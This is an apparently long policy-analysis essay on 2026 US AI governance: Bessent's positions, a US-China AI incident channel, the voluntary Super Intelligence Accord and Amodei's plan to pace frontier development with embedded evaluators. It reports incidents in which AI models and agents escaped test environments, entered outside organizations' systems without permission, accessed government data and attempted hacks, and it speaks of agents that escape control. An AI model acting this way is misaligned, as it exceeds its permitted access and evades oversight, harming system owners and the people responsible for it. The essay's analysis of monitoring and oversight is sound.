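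Bessent also wanted more American open-weight models, which he calls open source. These models have public trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter them. According to Revell, he reasoned that Chinese companies copy the abilities of closed American models by distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), and that open American models would help counter this. In a FedScoop quote from the same hearing, he linked open models to his fear of regulatory capture. A few large labs can't close off the market if anyone can build on a good free model.

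In October, however, he described the Chinese open-weight models as a danger. They were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, he told Axios, but came "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world". Any open-weight model, including an American one, has that problem to some degree, because users can remove the developer's safeguards. His argument from responsibility is also hard to apply to such models, since a developer that has published its model can no longer slow it down, withdraw it or see what people do with it. Bessent has not said in any of these interviews and hearings who should pay when someone else alters such a model and does harm with it.

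### The notification mechanism

Bessent's third proposal was that the United States and China tell each other when something goes seriously wrong with AI. It grew out of talks he led. At the Beijing summit in May, the two governments had discussed a protocol for keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists. Bessent said then that China was interested in talking only because the United States was ahead.

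By September the U.S. and Chinese governments were both resisting the labs' call for a slowdown, for different reasons. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, quoted the Chinese Foreign Ministry's warning against "fear-mongering". Bessent would say something similar about the AI community two weeks later. He told Curi and Caputo that Washington was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks", and that the talks would cover both open and closed models.

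Bessent raised the mechanism with Vice Premier He Lifeng on Sunday 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He justified it by pointing to other activities that cross borders, in which he thought openness between the two leading powers was better than secrecy. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that he presented it as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although they were what Beijing most wanted to discuss.

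Nobody has published a list of what the two governments would report. Bessent told Axios that his talks with He had covered AI agents that escape control, and non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said it had helped the Chinese realize how powerful the technology was. A leak like that from one country to the other seems an obvious thing to report. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. It was serious and involved agents out of control, but the attacker and the victim were both companies that Washington might prefer to deal with at home. Without a threshold for reporting, it is impossible to say whether the US would have told China about it.

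Stanciuc reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal and that its negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". But the next day Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a direct line for AI incidents and meet again on AI in two months, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

The agreement came at the end of that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed on 26 September that the two sides would establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House announced the same two measures but called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders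 had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though Xinhua continued to use the older term.

It is therefore odd that Axios ran the headline "U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China" a week later, on 3 October. Brown wrote that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Her article mentions the talks before Xi's visit but not the agreement that followed, and it doesn't explain why the proposal was still to come. The interview is unlikely to have been an old recording, because Bessent mentioned OpenAI's shelved model, which dates it to the week after Xi's visit. More probably, the two governments had agreed to have a channel but not how to use it, so Bessent still had to propose which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them and to whom. Axios may also have missed the announcement.

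Later events fit the first explanation. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. He expected the new dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

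Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that one of the main achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on that interview, does not mention the incident channel. As of early December, both governments have agreed to create the channel, but none of these reports describes it as working.

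Even a working channel would carry news of an accident only after it happened. A government can pass on only what it knows, so the American side would depend on labs reporting their own failures promptly. Each side would also have to admit weaknesses to its main rival. But a warning that arrives within hours could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Bessent said one purpose of the wider dialogue was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems." The next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

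## The administration's policy of growth and self-regulation

President Trump had set the policy Bessent was working within, and defended it more bluntly than Bessent did. On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay came out, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The same week, he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the United States has one "in spades".

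That is hard to reconcile with the post's other claim, which Pringle also reported, that the government already had ample power over AI companies. Strong existing law would restrain companies whoever is president, whereas protection that comes only from the president depends on one person's judgment and ends when that person leaves office. The post probably means that the powers exist and the president decides when to use them. Bessent described much the same arrangement to Axios, with the labs in charge and the government reserving the right to step in. Without written rules, however, a company can't know in advance what would make the government intervene.

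Trump's jibe that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel" questioned Amodei's sincerity but did not address his reasons for wanting to slow down. By the end of the month, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", meaning a favorite villain of Trump's political movement. Even so, he was one of the executives who met with Trump at the White House on 29 September to sign the Accord.

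### The case for growth first

The policy long predates the September warnings. On 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump ordered officials to draw up an AI plan. According to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, he wanted to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote prosperity and national security. The resulting plan focused on innovation, infrastructure and global influence, though it also covered preventing misuse by malicious actors.

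In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He refused to sign a non-binding statement on AI that nearly 60 countries supported, as Corporate Knights' *Paris summit shows that progress on AI governance doesn't depend on U.S.* reports. By the summer of 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described the federal position as "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first". "Adoption-first" means the government's priority is getting people and businesses to use AI.

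A good case for this policy starts with what people lose when AI is delayed. Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. If he is even partly right, a rule that holds the technology back for a year deprives people of a year of higher incomes and better medicine. Few would notice, because people who would have benefited from an earlier drug never find out. Regulators tend to add to the loss, since the public blames them for accidents they allowed but seldom for benefits they held up.

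AI is also a source of national power. Trump wrote, in a line Pringle quoted, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mythos is an example of what he might mean, because a model that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to a spy agency as to a bank. Washington can regulate American labs but not foreign ones, so its rules could slow the United States while its rivals carried on.

Supporters of the policy can also argue that existing laws already apply to AI. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes with or without AI, and people injured by a product can sue its maker. In June the government took two Anthropic models offline using export controls that Congress had written for other purposes. Securities law also requires companies, including the labs, to tell investors about serious risks before selling them shares. Basu reported that Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology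 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A new law would need definitions that still made sense several generations of models later, and the largest labs would have the most influence over the drafting.

But existing law works better against criminals than against accidents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have to show that a person, rather than an AI agent, had the necessary intent. Civil lawsuits don't require intent in the same way, but they come after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The claim that existing law is sufficient is therefore weakest for Amodei's greatest worry, that labs would lose control of their own models.

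The growth argument also depends on the danger being small. If there were a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, a few years of faster growth would not come close to justifying that risk. The administration can accept much of the criticism about jobs or electricity prices and keep its policy, but it can't accept that estimate. This helps explain why Trump said "hoax" and why Bessent, who was more careful, still complained of alarmism.

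### The text of the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence put the policy into writing. Trump signed it on Tuesday 29 September after a private lunch at the White House, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, which may be why he did not sign. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, noted that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, attended but did not sign. Amazon trains its own models, so at least one large American developer is not among the signers.

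The document has one page of text and one of signatures. The signers opened by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Bessent had told CNBC much the same thing eight days earlier. The signers then committed to four layers of controls, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

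The first layer is the company's own controls. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each also promised to make sure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this promise followed a series of incidents at three of the six signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it could catch problems that a review just before release would miss.

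In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment. In the fourth, each company sets up an independent board committee, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord follows the structure of the system that large American companies use to check their accounts, but without the threat of legal punishment. Those companies have internal financial controls, staff who test the controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Most of that system is backed by law. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a board to inspect auditors and made chief executives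 certify their companies' accounts under threat of prison.

The description of the auditor's job also has a serious weakness. The passage quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the auditor is to judge whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what it intends, an auditor could honestly give a good report to a lab with weak controls, provided they worked as designed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the developers could define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

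The company also picks the auditor and would normally pay for the audit. A strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor called for rules to govern auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by others. The auditor has an obvious interest in such rules, but the complaint is believable because it comes from someone who would have to compete in this market.

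The Accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, names nobody to enforce them, and sets no deadline for any of the four layers. None of the layers requires a company to publish an audit or show it to the government, and none limits how fast a company can develop its models. A committee of directors that learned of a dangerous fault would have to make sure the company fixed it, but the company could keep training the model in the meantime.

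Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it voluntary. In practice the two descriptions mean the same thing, because a company that breaks a moral obligation risks its reputation and the president's anger but breaks no law. The promise could still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises as deception. It might have a case against a lab that advertised independent audits and never held any. Much would depend on whether the commission wanted to sue, and the Accord's loose wording would help the lab's defense.

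### "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of a new era. Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law. Kanchwala noted that the Accord uses the new name only in its title.

The change makes it easy to confuse AI in general with what researchers call superintelligence, which is what Coxon was warning about. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that the Accord's title refers to AI in general. The new name could also affect arguments about legislation, because in the government's new vocabulary, the ban on superintelligence that Sanders wanted would sound like a ban on all AI. There is no evidence that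 Trump chose the term for this purpose. He said "super" was the simplest and best word.

### A start or a finished job

Trump said the Accord is "almost like a constitution in a way" and "really is a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026), which quotes *The Guardian*. He was claiming credit for protecting people from AI two weeks after calling the fear of it a hoax. The comparison with a constitution is weak because a constitution sets out who has power over whom, and the Accord gives nobody power over the companies.

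Sacks treated the matter as settled, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". He had asked for a law requiring outside assessors inside every lab, but got only a promise of outside auditors, with no law requiring them.

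The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not the law required it. Amodei could read the first statement as an opening for legislation, while Sacks could read the second as proof that legislation was unnecessary.

### The criticism that self-regulation had already failed

Critics got new evidence against the Accord that same day. While Altman was on stage at the developer conference, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Also that day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made the government's voluntary safety reviews mandatory.

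The *Times* report is damaging to self-regulation because it describes a failure by a company's leadership. According to the report, people at OpenAI saw the danger and said so, but the executives with the power to act did not. If that happened, better monitoring alone would not have helped. The consequences have also reached the government. Nextgov, which published Robles's article, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

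The companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House that included internal and external security testing before release. Three years later, models from three of those four companies had escaped their test environments. There might have been more incidents without the commitments, but they clearly were not enough.

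The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the Accord could work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler had been harsher about an earlier White House framework for AI, writing in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." The Brookings Institution, which published the article, discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.

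Sacks answered for the administration that the companies had now accepted responsibility. Supporters could add that the Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas Congress would have needed at least months to pass a law. The signers also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is easier than amending a statute. The public learned of most of the incidents from the companies themselves, which would have a reason to keep quiet if they feared punishment.

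The fourth layer addresses the failure the *Times* described. If the safety team and the auditors report to independent directors, an executive can't make a warning go away by ignoring it. This is the best feature of the Accord, though it depends on directors willing to overrule a successful chief executive. OpenAI's board tried that when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

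Trump's own answer was weaker than any of these. When asked why the rules were not tougher, he said that the AI chief executives "love" America, according to Kanchwala. That may well be true, but it does not ensure that they will heed warnings, since the OpenAI executives who set aside the warnings presumably loved the country too.

### Bessent and Trump compared

Bessent gave the Axios interview within days of the signing, and his advice that worried labs should slow down accepts the Accord's opening declaration as written. He and Trump wanted nearly the same policy but gave different reasons for it. The table lists their reasons from September and early October.

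| Point | Trump | Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Reality of the risk | The fear that AI will destroy humanity is a hoax | A catastrophe is unlikely, but the country has to prepare for one |
| Responsibility | Companies police themselves, and a strong president is the guardrail | The labs' managers are responsible and must stay liable for harm |
| New rules | Existing powers are enough | Large labs would capture new rules, but the government can intervene |
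| Talks with China | Agreed with Xi on a dialogue and an incident channel | Led the talks and proposed the channel |

Trump and Bessent differ over risk, but less than it seems. Trump was rejecting the most extreme fear, and a person can think extinction absurd and still worry about hackers or runaway agents. His agreement with Xi to set up a channel for their governments to warn each other would make no sense if he thought all AI risk was a hoax. Bessent had spent months on the danger to banks and never described the whole subject as invented.

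Trump and Bessent were further apart on responsibility. Bessent's main point on CNBC was that the government must not take responsibility for what the labs do. But if the president is the only guardrail AI needs, the government has already taken that responsibility, and voters could fairly blame Trump for the next serious accident. They also differed on why they trusted the executives, Trump because of their patriotism and Bessent because they would have to pay for any damage. Bessent's reason is better because it would still apply to a careless or greedy executive.

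The two positions hardly differed on new rules. Bessent's is more useful to the administration, though, because people can accept it without believing that the danger is imaginary. An official who has read the reports on the summer's incidents could repeat it sincerely.

### The policy after the interview

On Sunday 4 October, the day after Axios published the interview, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vance and Bessent would be members. As director of national intelligence (DNI), Clayton oversees the country's spy agencies, so the choice of him as leader suggests that Trump saw AI largely as a matter of national security. Clayton also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and knows how audits and corporate disclosure work, which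 is relevant to the four layers.

The force may have come from Trump's suggestion at the signing that a committee could oversee the industry. Kanchwala noted then that it was unclear who would sit on such a committee or whether its decisions would be binding. The announcement made the membership clear, but the Accord, which the companies had signed five days earlier, gives the force no authority over them.

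Trump softened his language the following month, moving away from "hoax" and closer to Bessent's position. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while adding that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg. Together, the two statements show that he had become more willing to admit the risk but no more willing to legislate against it. He presumably meant guardrails that companies set for themselves.

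The Accord eventually gained deadlines. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines weaken one of the criticisms from the autumn and give outsiders something definite to check. They also give the companies until nearly three months after Bessent defended "safe acceleration" in October to hire the auditors who were supposed to help make it safe. A company that misses the hiring deadline will still face no penalty under the Accord.

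## Amodei's case, and whether it lacked solutions

Amodei wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* as an enthusiast for AI. He predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he had personal reasons for wanting that soon. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thought that refusing to build AI would deny people such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

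Until 2026, Amodei thought a lab could avoid both mistakes by investing heavily in safety as it went. Faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in changed his mind. Fast progress would be welcome if models reliably behaved well, but badly behaved models can do more damage as they become more powerful, and Amodei feared that combination. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

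### What pacing would involve

Under pacing, each lab would take enough time to align and safeguard a new model, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had done so. The speed of development would depend on the progress of the safety work, and the outline of the plan gives no maximum rate. In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

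Amodei had dismissed the 2023 letter by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. His own answer was research on current models, which he called "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers build it badly. Researchers can watch a model cheat or deceive, work out what in its training produced the behavior, and change the training. Amodei also wanted time for the public to decide how society should use the technology.

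This answer assumes that a year or two of such research would make a large difference. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubted this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's claim was more modest, at least in September, when he wrote that the time could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long alignment research will take, which no one yet knows.

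### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic already published safety information in its risk reports and model cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), which run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, drew attention to Amodei's admission in his own essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei's first step was meant to fix this by putting outsiders where they could see what a company leaves out.

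Embedded evaluators would work inside a lab on a continuing basis, checking whether it keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping judge the alignment of its models, including their training process. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control.

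Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. An outsider can count a lab's releases but can't tell how fast its unreleased models are improving. No lab will want to slow down if it suspects the others of racing ahead in secret, and evaluators could ease that suspicion.

He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. American regulators station examiners full time at the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question managers. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power. A bank examiner's agency can order a bank to change its practices and fine it if it refuses, but it keeps most of its findings secret. Amodei's evaluators could publish their findings but couldn't order changes.

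Karpf objected that banks have supervisors only because the government requires them, and that voluntary monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so badly paid evaluators would soon apply to work there, while well-paid ones would depend on the company's money. Karpf compared the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

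These are good objections to a voluntary scheme, but Amodei had asked governments to make the scheme compulsory for other frontier companies. Karpf's first objection therefore supports the request that the administration turned down. Bank supervision offers a possible answer to his second. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges fees to the national banks it supervises and pays its examiners from the pooled fees, so no examiner's pay depends on a single bank. The office is part of Bessent's Treasury and is one of the best models for what Amodei wanted.

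Anthropic started with a less independent arrangement. On 18 September, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would assess alignment, test safeguards and red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses). Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

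In the same announcement, published three days before Bessent's CNBC interview, Anthropic wrote that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility," so it and Bessent agreed on at least that point.

Amodei hoped that other labs would copy the first step without waiting for a law, a mechanism he calls the Race to the Top. He explained in November that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he wrote, the other companies almost always take an interest in the practice. Altman matched the commitment within hours. He called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same". Manton Reece reproduces Altman's reply in a blog post also called *Pacing the Frontier*.

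### Coordination among companies in democracies

In Amodei's second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Companies in many industries write technical standards together, and labs can usually compare ways of testing a model without much legal risk.

Limits on progress are harder. Antitrust law is an obstacle even if the labs have a good motive, because cartels raise prices by agreeing to produce less. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release weaker models for a year, customers could argue that they had paid more for less. This is why Amodei asked for government support and an antitrust waiver.

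The waiver was the most unpopular part of the plan, and Bessent was only one of its critics. Four days after his interview came out, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and offered a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They blamed the government for the failure to lead that Bessent had attributed to the AI community.

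A waiver would also have achieved less than either side seemed to assume. It would have let labs agree to slow down, but it would not have required any of them to agree or to keep to the agreement. A law that set the same limit for every lab would bind them all without a deal between them. Amodei seems to have moved toward this view. In September he described the second step as something companies would do with government support, but in November he described it as governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI".

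### Coordination with authoritarian governments

The third step was for governments alone. Amodei wanted the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible", while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". They would start with agreements in everyone's interest. Nolan gave his example, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

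That is a sensible place to start because it requires little trust. An engineered disease could spread back to the country that released it, so a government has its own reasons to keep such a ban. A limit on the pace of AI would require more trust. A country that cheated might gain a decisive lead, so the other country would want proof that it wasn't cheating.

That proof would be hard to get. Training a frontier model takes a very large data center, which satellites can photograph, and many advanced chips, whose sales governments can try to trace. Neither method shows what the computers are doing. Evaluators embedded in the labs could find out, but it is hard to imagine China giving American evaluators free access to its labs, or the United States admitting Chinese ones.

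In November Amodei added the condition that the United States should cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In September, Beijing had wanted to discuss those controls more than anything else. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, had already asked how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects to lose the AI race has less reason to help its rival develop AI safely, though it might still agree to exchange warnings about accidents.

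| Step | Who has to act | Commitment or request | Position on 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier lab, and governments to make it compulsory | A commitment by Anthropic and a request to everyone else | Anthropic had a deal with Accenture, Altman had promised the same access at OpenAI, and the Accord's signers had promised outside assessments |
| Coordination in democracies | The labs together, with legal help from governments | Request | No agreed limit on pace and no antitrust waiver |
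| Coordination with authoritarian states | The US and other democratic governments | Request | The US and China had agreed to create an incident channel and hold a dialogue on AI |

Bessent was responsible for much of the progress on the third step, and in November Amodei applauded the result. Bessent's complaint about a lack of solutions is strange, since he was carrying out part of one when he made it.

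### The June call for binding rules

Amodei had published another set of proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, three months before the September essay. It called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. In 2025 Anthropic had supported laws in California and New York that make labs disclose their safety procedures, because Amodei thought the risks were still too vague for stricter rules. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here". The main evidence was Mythos, which had also alarmed Bessent.

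Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favoritism. Labs would also have to report serious incidents promptly and protect their models from theft.

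Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing alongside the essay, and a separate policy framework for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Amodei suggested wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paying job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He also wanted drug regulators to prepare for a surge in new treatments so that regulation would not delay AI's benefits. He thanked the Trump administration for its executive order, which Bessent had helped write, and called it a step in the right direction.

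The June proposals mainly targeted finished models, so they would have done less about an accident during a lab's own tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The September plan filled that gap with evaluators who monitor models during training. thezvi reported that Amodei had also signed the July statement by lab employees.

### Whether the warnings came without solutions

Bessent was wrong if he meant that Amodei had warned of danger and proposed nothing. By 3 October, Amodei had published a three-step plan and a call for binding rules, and Anthropic had published a legislative proposal and hired its first embedded evaluators. Bessent probably knew about some of this. His September testimony about a waiver suggests that he knew something about the plan's second step, although he had the wrong kind of waiver in mind.

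Bessent might have meant that asking other people to act doesn't solve anything, which fits his comparison with Hannibal Lecter. But the first step of Amodei's plan was a commitment, and he has no power to slow OpenAI or sign an agreement with China, so he had to ask others to do those things. Any solution to a problem that needs several parties to act together has to include a request. Bessent's notification mechanism was a request too, since it needed Beijing's consent.

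Bessent would have had a stronger case if he had said that Amodei left the hard parts open. That supports his complaint only if "solutions" means something like a worked-out scheme. The outline of the September plan didn't specify how slow was slow enough. There were no standards for the evaluators' work, no settled way of paying them, and no good method for checking on China. Above all, pacing would only give people more time to look for a solution to the alignment problem, and they might not find one.

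These criticisms are fair, and Amodei might accept most of them, but they show that his solution was incomplete, not that he lacked one. The June proposals were also more specific than Bessent's "safe acceleration" or notification mechanism, since Bessent had set no threshold for using either the government's reserved power or the channel to China. If Amodei's proposals don't count as solutions because they are unfinished, Bessent's don't either.

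Bessent may instead have known what Amodei had proposed and thought it would make things worse, because he feared regulatory capture. Karpf, who wanted far more regulation than Bessent did, shared part of this suspicion. He thought every piece of the plan favored Anthropic, partly because it would force rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already ran. But a rule can help the company that suggested it and still make people safer, so to justify his complaint, Bessent would have to show that the proposals could not reduce the danger. From what he told Congress, I suspect this explanation is the closest to what he had in mind. If so, he disagreed with Amodei's proposals but spoke as if Amodei had made none.

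Bessent's complaint fails as a criticism of Amodei. It is true only if "some of the AI community" excluded Amodei and meant people such as Jacob Coxon, a departing researcher who had offered no remedy. In that case, it would not answer the lab chiefs whose names several outlets attached to it.

### Evaluators, a leaked bill and five principles

Anthropic's independent evaluators had only just started work when Bessent spoke. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

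Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian technology site, described the terms on which Anthropic gave independent researchers employee-level access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic could not veto what they published, but it could demand redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

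Two METR reviews from 5 November show how such access can work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator captured by the company would be unlikely to publish that. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, so readers have to take METR's word for much of what it concluded.

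Anthropic's draft bill gave its case weaker support. On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft did not require evaluators to have a license, although in June Amodei had wanted the government to authorize and inspect private evaluators. It also let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

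The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would displace so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The draft may well have existed when Bessent spoke with Allen, but Anthropic could not have answered him with a document it was keeping confidential.

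In his more ambitious November sequel, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Labs would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organizations would have to test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as release.

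The fourth principle was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A lab with a much more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which he thought helpful but too short. The fifth principle was pacing. Amodei's idea was to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Lifland preferred to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research.

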